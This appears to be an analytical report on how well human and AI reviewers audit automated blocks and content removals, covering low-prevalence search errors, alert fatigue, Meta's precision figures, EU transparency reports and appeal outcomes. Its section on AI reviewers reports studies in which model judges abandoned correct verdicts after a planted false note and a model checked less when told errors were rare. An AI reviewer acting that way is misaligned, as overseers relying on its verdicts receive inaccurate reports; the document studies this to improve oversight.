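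In an audit where 1% of blocks are wrong, the wrongful block is the rare target. After dozens of correct blocks in a row, a reviewer will expect the next one to be correct too. Kunar and colleagues describe two changes in people who search for rare targets: they give up sooner, and they become less willing to say that they have found one. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target stays about the same. Signal detection theory measures that ability as

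$$d' = z(s) - z(e)$$

where $s$ and $e$ are again the shares of wrongful and correct blocks that a reviewer faults, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who recognises 80% and faults 5% has a $d'$ of about 2.5. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant and faults only 1% of correct blocks, the formula implies that recognition falls to 56%. For 1,000 blocks, 10 of them wrong, the results would be:

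| Reviewer | Wrongful blocks recognised | Correct blocks faulted | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to find fault | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 5.8% |
| Reluctant | 5 or 6 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 1.6% |

The reluctant reviewer's figure is much closer to the true 1%, yet more legitimate users stay blocked. An auditor who looked only at the total would think the review had improved. The correction for reviewer mistakes can also go wrong. If half the cases in the calibration set are wrongful blocks, reviewers will probably recognise a larger share of wrongful blocks in that set than in the real audit.

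Some kinds of wrongful block are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer might learn to spot the common mistake of blocking a traveller but still miss the rare one of blocking someone who uses a screen reader.

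All of these experiments used pictures, while a reviewer of blocks reads records and may be able to phone the user, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Its direction is also uncertain. A conference abstract from the Vision Sciences Society discusses an opposite effect, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rarer, so reviewers who rarely saw a wrongful block might start to fault borderline ones. Earlier work suggests that feedback helps determine which effect occurs, and auditors often get little feedback.

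### Alert fatigue

Security staff have long complained about a related problem, alert fatigue, which is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Alahmadi and colleagues documented the burden in 2022. *CORTEX* (2025) cites their study for the high false positive rates of security tools and the manual checking these cause, and *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) cites it for the ambiguity of many alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that large operations still receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible share are confirmed break-ins. A typical organisation's load can be much smaller, as Kohgadai's median is about 100 a day.

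Fatigue affects alert triage and block audits in opposite ways. An analyst who has closed hundreds of false alarms starts to expect them and may dismiss a real attack, while an auditor who has confirmed hundreds of correct blocks may approve a wrongful one for the same reason. Interviews and surveys are good evidence that analysts feel overloaded, but they cannot measure mistakes that people never noticed. Counting those mistakes requires an experiment in which the correct answers are known.

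Very few studies have examined how this develops when people work beside an AI agent for months. Bilal and colleagues searched the network and IT operations literature up to August 28, 2026, and found no study devoted mainly to the long-term human factors of an operational language-model agent. Some studies had asked the people responsible for handling an incident whether the AI's diagnosis seemed correct or readable, but those questions don't measure automation bias, fatigue or loss of skill.

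*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (September 2026) begins to fill the gap. Its researchers spent about fourteen months in a university SOC with 10 to 20 student analysts and two full-time analysts, and built an AI companion that the analysts used on live tickets. Such close observation can reveal how habits form, but measuring how often analysts catch errors would also require planting mistakes.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

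In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and, drawing on research on automation bias, argued that people cannot provide the oversight that most of these policies expect. Worse, requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because it lets an agency adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and leave that reviewer to take the blame when something goes wrong.

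The argument applies to automated blocks. A platform might tell its users that a person reviews every disabled account. If those reviewers did no better than the analysts in Bono's experiment who saw a false "malicious" verdict, they would leave more than half of the wrongful blocks in place. Yet the promise of review would make the system easier for the platform to defend.

One reply is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other part of a system. Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment supports this, since changing the screen raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the advice was wrong. Green partly agrees, proposing that an agency should have to show evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. For automated blocks, a regulator could require a company to plant 100 known wrongful blocks among its reviewers' cases and report how many the reviewers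 caught. If they caught 46, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 37% to 56%, enough to refute a claim that human review catches three quarters of errors.

This reply is convincing only if a bad result has consequences. A company that measures a 46% detection rate and keeps advertising human review is doing what Green objects to. Testing the reviewers also does not show whether the blocking rule is fair. If a rule bans everyone who shares an address with an abuser, a reviewer who applies it perfectly can still confirm blocks of innocent people.

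### Remedies for human reviewers

**Hiding the verdict** prevents automation bias but also removes useful information. In Bono's experiment, analysts without AI were far better at catching attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, but they called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% among analysts who saw the agent's correct verdict. Reviewers in an audit of blocks know that every case is a block, so deleting the verdict from the file does not hide it unless the auditor mixes in cases that the system allowed. If reviewers need help with difficult cases, arguments for and against the block are probably safer than a single recommendation.

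**Two independent reviewers**, with a third to break ties, can greatly reduce false findings. The chance that at least two of three reviewers recognise a wrongful block is

$$s^2(3-2s)$$

and the same formula applies to $e$. If each reviewer recognises 80% of wrongful blocks and faults 5% of correct ones, the three together recognise 90% and fault 0.7%. In 1,000 blocks with 10 wrong, they would find nine of the ten and fault about seven correct blocks instead of 50. The third reviewer has to look at only about one case in ten, so the cost is roughly 2.1 reviews per block.

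But a majority vote finds fewer errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer misses more than half of them. If each recognises 40%, a majority of three recognises only 35%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this effect in data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, individuals missed 51.1% on average, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. An auditor who wants to find wrongly blocked people, and not just count them, could reopen a case whenever either of two reviewers objects. If each reviewer recognises 40% of the errors, this would find 64% of them, but it would also produce more false findings.

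These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but two people who read the same incomplete record will not. Experiments on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results, and researchers disagree about what one of them showed. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wolfe's group as evidence that a second searcher helps. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite the same study as evidence that it does not, as does *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

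**Planted cases** have better support. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary ones without noticeably increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted displays raised detection of rare targets from 68% to 76%. They seem to work mainly by making targets feel more common. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, though mostly to train and monitor staff.

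The choice of planted cases matters, because students who searched for two letters got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in the planted displays. An auditor would therefore need known wrongful blocks of every important kind, perhaps from successful appeals or staged harmless activity. Adding 200 of these to a sample of 1,000 would raise the share of wrongful blocks among the cases reviewers see from 1% to 17.5%, and at two minutes each would add less than seven hours of work. The auditor must exclude the planted cases when calculating the error rate. Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit on a medical labelling platform, where workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback cases contained them, although only 20% of the real cases did. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

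Forcing people to respond more slowly has failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, detection improved even though people spent no longer on the displays without a target. A minimum review time could still stop a reviewer from approving blocks in two seconds, but the reviewer may just wait for the time to pass.

**Rotation** has only indirect support. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage when targets are rare. If so, shorter shifts or a change of task might help. But Kunar and colleagues mention research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratories may not occur in real mammography, where readers care about the result. They also found that stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses among untrained participants. Reviewers who know how a locked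 account harms its owner might likewise check more carefully.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer can check every block. The auditor needs to measure separately what share of wrongful blocks it recognises and what share of correct ones it faults. Companies will be tempted to judge it by how often it agrees with experts, but when 1% of blocks are wrong, a model that approves every block agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time.

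*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports similar measures for an AI that checks scientific papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the AI flagged (83%), but it found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Among the confirmed mistakes, the AI rated 76 as serious and people rated 86 as serious, with 62 in common. Checking a paper differs from reviewing a block, but the gap between 83% and 60% shows why it is not enough to confirm a model's findings without also measuring what it misses.

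AI review is much cheaper than human review. At a hypothetical wage of \$40 an hour, 1,000 two-minute human reviews cost about \$1,330. If each AI review cost 10 cents, the same money would pay for 13,300. A thorough investigation with many searches would cost more, and a model may check less when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial summaries by looking up individual figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The model checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. If an auditor tells such a model that 1% of blocks are wrong, it may therefore check less, much as people do.

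AI reviewers can also defer to an earlier verdict, even when they have tools to investigate for themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. The models could run code and inspect the results. The experimenters then added one false sentence stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Adding this sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a model had previously got right. In one case, the model confirmed that all 200 database rows had moved correctly but still marked the task as failed.

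In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models tested, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two models changed their verdicts more often in longer investigations. A note attributed to an earlier AI judge had less influence than one attributed to an expert, but its influence was still substantial. Simple countermeasures reduced the problem but did not remove it. These models are no longer the newest, but an auditor can avoid much of the risk by giving the reviewer only the evidence and not the blocking agent's conclusion.

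Withholding the conclusion does not help if both models make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose a gap in the company's records causes half of an agent's wrongful blocks, and the AI auditor recognises none of these but 60% of the rest. It would find 30% of the wrongful blocks, however many cases it checked. Using different models helps with some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false findings, which would also accumulate when several systems review the same case.

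The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy, including more votes and different prompts, did not fix it. People may not share this weakness, but they also miss many errors. In another study that the paper cites, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, and omissions were no harder for them to catch than other mistakes.

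Missing information is a likely cause of wrongful blocks by AI security agents. A second model that searched the same records as Roy and Singh's agent would probably reject the innocent explanation too, but a reviewer who phoned the employee's manager might learn that the employee had a duty nobody had recorded.

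## Published accuracy figures and outside audits of platforms

In December 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began publishing how often its removals are found correct when reviewers recheck a sample. Content moderation is one of the easier places to run a sample audit because reviewers can reread a removed post, an advantage that auditors of declined payments lack. A company could use the same method to check an AI security agent, but error rates for posts and comments don't indicate how often such an agent isolates the wrong laptop.

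### How Meta counts wrongful removals

Meta samples the content it has acted against, and reviewers label each item as breaking Meta's rules or not. From these labels, Meta estimates precision, the share of its actions that were correct, as a 95% range, for example 98% to 99%. Meta's explanation of this example mistakenly describes the 9,800 to 9,900 correct removals in every 10,000 as incorrect. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 removals for a range this narrow, but Meta's description doesn't include sample sizes.

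To estimate the number of wrongful removals, Meta works through the types of violation one at a time and adds up the results:

$$W = \sum_k N_k(1-P_k)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of removals of type $k$ and $P_k$ their precision. The separate steps matter because the types differ so much in size. Each quarter, Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of items as spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam items with 95% precision and 8 million violent ones with 70% precision. The spam removals include 15 million errors and the others 2.4 million. The combined precision is 94.4%, and applying that to the violent items alone would give only about 450,000 errors. When a type has too few samples, Meta borrows the precision of the next broader group, which could cause this kind of undercount.

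A removal counts as "correct" if it follows Meta's rules, whether or not it is fair. The figures combine automated removals with those made by human reviewers, and they cover most but not all enforcement.

Meta defines both measures only for content, so they exclude account closures. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025 and closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically. Most of those accounts were probably fake, but wrongly closing an account usually harms its owner far more than wrongly removing a comment.

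Labelling mistakes can also shift the result. Suppose labellers report that 9% of removals were wrong. If each item had one labeller, who recognises 80% of wrongful removals but marks 5% of correct ones as wrong, the true figure would be 5.3%. If three such labellers decided each item by majority vote, it would be 9.3%. Meta says it "may" use two labellers and a tiebreaker, so the size of this error depends on how often it does.

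### One removal in ten

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The change on Facebook may be only sampling error, since detecting a one-point difference would take a simple random sample of about 6,600 removals in each period. The rise on Instagram is more convincing, and would mean almost 40% fewer wrongful removals if the total number of removals stayed the same.

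Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the same quarter of 2025. This is compatible with one error in every ten removals, because the 0.1% is a share of all content rather than of removals. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's own summary of the quarter gives only percentages, but the counts are consistent with them. At 90% precision, 36.5 million errors imply 365 million removals on Facebook, which is plausible for a service that acts against hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter. At 87%, 16.2 million errors imply about 125 million removals on Instagram.

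Meta put the total amount of content at "hundreds of billions" of items. The table assumes 200 billion.

| | Items | Share of all content | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All content | 200 billion | 100% | – |
| Removed | 490 million | 0.25% | 100% |
| Wrongly removed | 52.7 million | 0.026% | 11% |

As with GitHub's error rate, the two percentages differ only in their denominator. Even at the smaller percentage, someone who posted or commented 1,000 times would have about a 23% chance of at least one wrongful removal if errors fell evenly on all content.

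Quarterly averages can also hide a sudden fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which despite its title covers the end of 2025, discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the fourth quarter. Meta did not say in the report how long the bug lasted or what kind of content it affected. In the previous quarter, wrongful removals averaged about 573,000 a day. If the bug had doubled that number for three days, about 1.7 million more items would have been wrongly removed, but the quarter's precision would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points.

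### Better accuracy or less enforcement

Meta's enforcement mistakes had been falling for most of 2025. In January it announced that it would look proactively only for serious violations and would generally wait for a user report before acting on milder ones. It also relaxed some of its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved since the previous quarter. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

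SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that much of the early improvement came from looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today made the same point about the third quarter and noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals had fallen by as much as 50%. If a platform halves its removals at the same precision, it also halves its mistaken removals.

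A higher threshold can produce a 75% reduction without a better detector. In this invented example, a platform keeps the same classifier but stops removing items with lower confidence scores.

| Threshold | Removed | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 million | 80 million | 20 million | 80% |
| High | 50 million | 45 million | 5 million | 90% |

Wrongful removals fall by 75% and precision rises by ten points, but 35 million rule-breaking items that the platform would have removed now stay up. The platform has not become better at telling rule-breaking posts from acceptable ones, though it might reasonably accept this trade-off, especially for mild insults.

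Meta responds that prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, stayed mostly the same. This is the right kind of evidence, since prevalence should rise if a platform merely stops enforcing its rules. But SMEX points out that Meta judged prevalence under the relaxed rules, so posts that were no longer forbidden no longer counted.

Labelling changes also affected reported prevalence. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content at about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and at 0.19% to 0.20% on Facebook in the third. It attributed the third-quarter increase largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures. If labelling changes can affect prevalence this much, a stable figure is weak evidence that enforcement stayed equally thorough.

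The evidence for real improvement is stronger in 2026. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models that found content its older systems had missed. Overall precision did not fall, as one would expect from a better detector. However, Meta had also begun using AI to help measure prevalence during this time.

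Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes an early test in which AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. A higher threshold could not produce both results. But Meta ran the test itself, in one policy area, and the test does not explain the fall in mistakes a year earlier.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group may define hate more broadly than Meta's current rules do, in which case some of the increase would not be an enforcement failure.

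Reduced enforcement probably explains much of the early fall in mistakes, but the published figures cannot show how much. To separate its effect from any improvement in accuracy, an auditor would need to measure both precision and recall under unchanged rules.

### The first common reports in the EU

Recall figures are now available for most of the largest platforms in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Until recently, each company chose its own report format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes the common template that replaced these formats. The first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025 and were due in late February 2026.

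*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the published accuracy figures for eight social media platforms. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave something alone.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
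| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

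The last column does not come from the platforms. It follows from the other three if they all describe the same set of items. With accuracy $a$, precision $p$ and recall $r$, the base rate must be

$$b = \frac{1-a}{r\,\frac{1-p}{p} + 1 - r}$$

The results suggest that the companies measured very different things. TikTok's figures imply a set in which 96% of the items broke the rules, perhaps because it included only items that its systems had already flagged. Removing everything in such a set would give 96% precision, so TikTok's 97.6% is only a small improvement. Facebook's figures imply a set in which few items broke the rules, closer to a sample of ordinary posts. Ranking the platforms by precision would therefore be meaningless.

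Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or systems. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original report on April 1, so anyone comparing the figures needs to check which version they came from.

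The strangest figure is YouTube's recall of 0.0015, or 0.15%. Taken literally, it means that in every million items, YouTube's automated systems catch 16 of the roughly 10,800 that break the rules and wrongly remove two or three others. Accuracy is still 98.9%, and it would also be 98.9% if YouTube switched the systems off, because nearly all items are legitimate.

But the literal reading is hard to believe. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, excluding ads. If automated systems took all of them with 86% precision, a recall of 0.15% would mean that users in the EU had posted some 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months, about 36 per monthly user. More likely, YouTube calculated recall on a different basis from its other figures. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube supplied ranges where the template asked for averages.

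The template calls for accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none by language or country. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn covered 22 languages, but in another they list it among the platforms that reported by country.

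These gaps could hide large differences. In its earlier report for Facebook, Meta gave, for each language, the share of automatically removed content that it later restored. The share ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. Some of the variation may come from how readily people appeal, but a difference that large is worth investigating.

### Why Meta's European figures look better

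In the EU reports, Meta's precision is 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, which means that four in every hundred removals on Facebook and three in every hundred on Instagram were wrongful. In Meta's global samples for the third quarter of 2025, the figures were nearly ten in every hundred on Facebook and nearly 13 on Instagram.

The EU figures describe automated systems, while the global ones include decisions by people. Automated systems handle more of the easy cases. In the first half of 2025, they made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment, and 81% of removals overall. If the automated removals were 96% correct, the remaining 19% would have to be only about 64% correct to bring the total down to 90%. That seems low even for difficult cases, so this difference probably does not explain the whole gap. Meta's systems may also work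 better on European content than elsewhere.

The method may also be different. For the first half of 2025, Meta based its European accuracy figure on an "automation overturn rate" rather than a labelled sample. It defines this rate as the share of all automated actions that it later reversed, not the share of appeals that succeeded. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Subtracting that from 100% gives 95.9%, very close to the precision figures in the next report.

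If Meta calculated precision this way, it would have counted every unreversed removal as correct, including those that nobody appealed. Meta calls the overturn rate only an approximate indicator, because some errors stay in place and some reversals do not correct an error. The resemblance could also be a coincidence. Recall cannot be calculated from reversals alone, so Meta must have used other information about the content it left up.

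The overall rate of 4.1% is also lower than the figure for any single language, which would be impossible if they all covered the same cases. The language figures cover only ordinary content on Facebook. The overall rate covers automated actions on both services and probably includes the very large number of account closures, few of which lead to an appeal.

Meta's global figures are better evidence of how often it wrongly removes content, because reviewers checked a sample of removals whether or not anyone had complained.

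### Reports that disagree with the public database

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons, for a public database. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million of them for the second half of 2025. Because the new reports use the same categories, outsiders can compare the two sources. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, Trujillo and colleagues found these totals:

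| Service | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

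For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of decisions in the database is reasonably close to the number in the platform's own report. The database contains less than 1% of the decisions that YouTube reported, and none of those that X reported. For actions that followed a report of illegal content, the database contains about 1.76 million from Snapchat, but Snapchat's own report lists fewer than 3,000. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms prepare their database entries and their reports through partly separate processes.

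The records are also unreliable on automation, which is what an auditor of automated blocks most needs to know. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, although they describe extensive automation in their reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. X also took a median of 30.9 days to submit its records and TikTok took 17.6, so the database would be little use for spotting a sudden fault on either platform.

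Such a database could in principle be a good starting point for a sample audit, but the sample would leave out any decisions missing from the database. Even a complete database would not be enough, because its records do not identify the posts or accounts concerned. Researchers can count removals by category and date, but they cannot read a removed post and decide whether the platform was right.

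Trujillo and colleagues rated the sources for qualities such as completeness and consistency. X scored 4.67 out of 5 for its report and the minimum of 1 for its database records. A platform can earn a high rating by filling in the template well, even if nobody has checked whether the reported 99.8% precision is true.

### What outside auditors checked

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must undergo an external audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services. Auditors gave a separate opinion on each obligation in the law, and 79% of these opinions were positive, up from 72% a year earlier. Another 15% were positive with comments, and 6% were negative.

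Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. A service can meet most of its obligations and still fail the audit as a whole. Overall opinions are also hard to compare. X had no negative opinion on any single obligation but failed overall because of the European Commission's ongoing investigations. Similar investigations led the auditors of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion.

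The weakest results concerned communication with users. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of opinions were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. On the duty to tell people the outcome of a complaint, 24% were negative, also up from 15%. Late replies were a common reason for negative opinions.

Platforms send notices to people whose content they restrict. Auditors' negative opinions on the main duty for these notices fell from 26% to 5%, but auditors still found many notices that arrived late or did not mention automation or how to appeal. A wrongful block is harder to correct when the person affected does not know that a machine made the decision or where to complain.

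The auditors also confirmed some of the problems in the public data, including duplicate and missing records in what platforms sent to the database, and differences between companies' internal data and their published reports. Some reports had no error rates for automated tools. About 22% of audit opinions on the basic duty to publish moderation reports were negative.

How much assurance a positive opinion gives depends on what the auditor tested. Auditors can test controls, which means checking whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them, or they can run substantive tests, which means examining the underlying data or cases directly. KPMG found that some audit reports had a table of the methods used, while others did not consistently specify the approach for each obligation. Booking.com's auditors relied mainly on substantive tests, and Zalando's never considered the company's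 controls sufficient on their own.

The obligation most closely related to wrongful blocking is the duty to enforce a platform's terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG concluded that every service met this duty, mostly by relying on processes and controls it had examined for other parts of the law. A company could train its reviewers well, document every step and offer an appeal form, and still get one removal in ten wrong.

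KPMG's chapters on platform terms, content moderation and transparency do not report an error rate based on auditors re-judging a sample of removals. Auditors may have examined individual decisions in some substantive tests, for instance to check whether a notice went out on time, but this would not show whether the post deserved removal. KPMG's comparison therefore provides no independent check on Meta's precision figures of 91% and 92%, or on any other platform's precision.

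Such a check of 1,000 removals would take about 70 hours of work, with two labellers for each item, a third to settle disagreements and two minutes per review. If 9% of the removals were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points, small enough to test a claim of 91% precision. The auditor would need to draw the sample from the platform's internal records and see the removed posts, which is not possible with the public database.

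## Evidence from appeals

A reviewer who rechecks a sample of blocks usually has only the records the blocking system used, but an appeal can add facts that only the user knows. For example, the owner of a disabled account may know that a thief was using it, and an employee may have an innocent explanation for an unusual login. An appeal also identifies a particular person who wants the block undone, while a sample audit mainly estimates how many such people there are.

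These advantages disappear if users cannot explain themselves, because a reviewer then learns only that the user disagrees. The European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, their appeal systems did not appear to accept explanations or supporting evidence.

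Appeals also miss many people. Some never learn that a block happened or that they can contest it, and others give up or can't reach the form. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, requires banned users to log in with the banned account to appeal, which excludes anyone who can no longer log in.

The overturn rate therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many blocks were wrong. Let $\theta$ be the share of blocks that were wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal, and $a_c$ the share of correctly blocked users who appeal. If staff decide every appeal correctly, then

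$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{\theta a_w}{\theta a_w + (1-\theta)a_c}$$

Suppose two services each make 10,000 blocks. At the first, 100 blocks are wrong. Half of the wrongly blocked users appeal, and so do 1% of the other blocked users. Staff reverse 50 of 149 appeals, or 34%. At the second, 1,000 blocks are wrong, but the appeal form is hard to find, and only 5% of users in each group appeal. Staff reverse 50 of 500 appeals, or 10%. The second service has the lower overturn rate even though it made ten times as many wrongful blocks.

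### Platform appeals and dispute bodies in the EU

The largest published total comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Over two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. This is strong evidence that platforms make many moderation errors. The 30% rate can't be applied to all decisions, however, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. In Meta's own global samples, about one removal in ten was wrong.

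Users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified under the Digital Services Act, though its decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Users who take this step are an even more selected group.

The newest detailed figures are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre, one of the certified bodies, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content.

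| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content left up after a report | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The last row covers the opposite mistake, where a platform failed to remove something. The overturn rate for removed content and suspended accounts combined was just under half.

The Centre decided 7,378 of about 10,300 cases (72%) without a review, ruling for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. If these count as reversals, the overturn rate rises from 59% to 88%. Defaults also inflated an earlier headline figure. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the Centre had ruled for users in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but around two thirds of those rulings were defaults. Users won only about half of the early cases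 that the Centre reviewed.

The overturn rate for account suspensions is almost meaningless because so many cases are missing. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it could review fewer than 150. Suppose it reviewed 150 of 5,000 and overturned 52. The share of the 5,000 suspensions that were wrong could then be anywhere from about 1%, if every unreviewed suspension was correct, to 98%, if every one was a mistake. The overturn rate would apply to the unreviewed cases only if the reviewed ones resembled them, and the platforms determined which cases the Centre saw. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent the text of the user's profile, which was little help.

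The Centre also refuses some of the disputes in which the user's own version of events would matter most, including those about hacked accounts and alleged child sexual abuse material.

Eder, Russo and colleagues compare several dispute bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of them work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the others work for Tremau, which sells moderation software. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in cases where it needed restricted content from a platform, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time.

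Users who win an appeal do not always get the account or post back. At User Rights, the final result matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. An auditor who counts favourable rulings as restored accounts would greatly overstate how many wrongful blocks these bodies correct.

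### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic's figures come from a system closer to AI security agents, because AI models help make the decisions. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), versions of Claude, which the company calls classifiers, power its systems for detecting and acting on violations. The classifiers look for particular kinds of misuse and do not investigate as an agent in a SOC would. Anthropic does not publish the share of bans made without human review.

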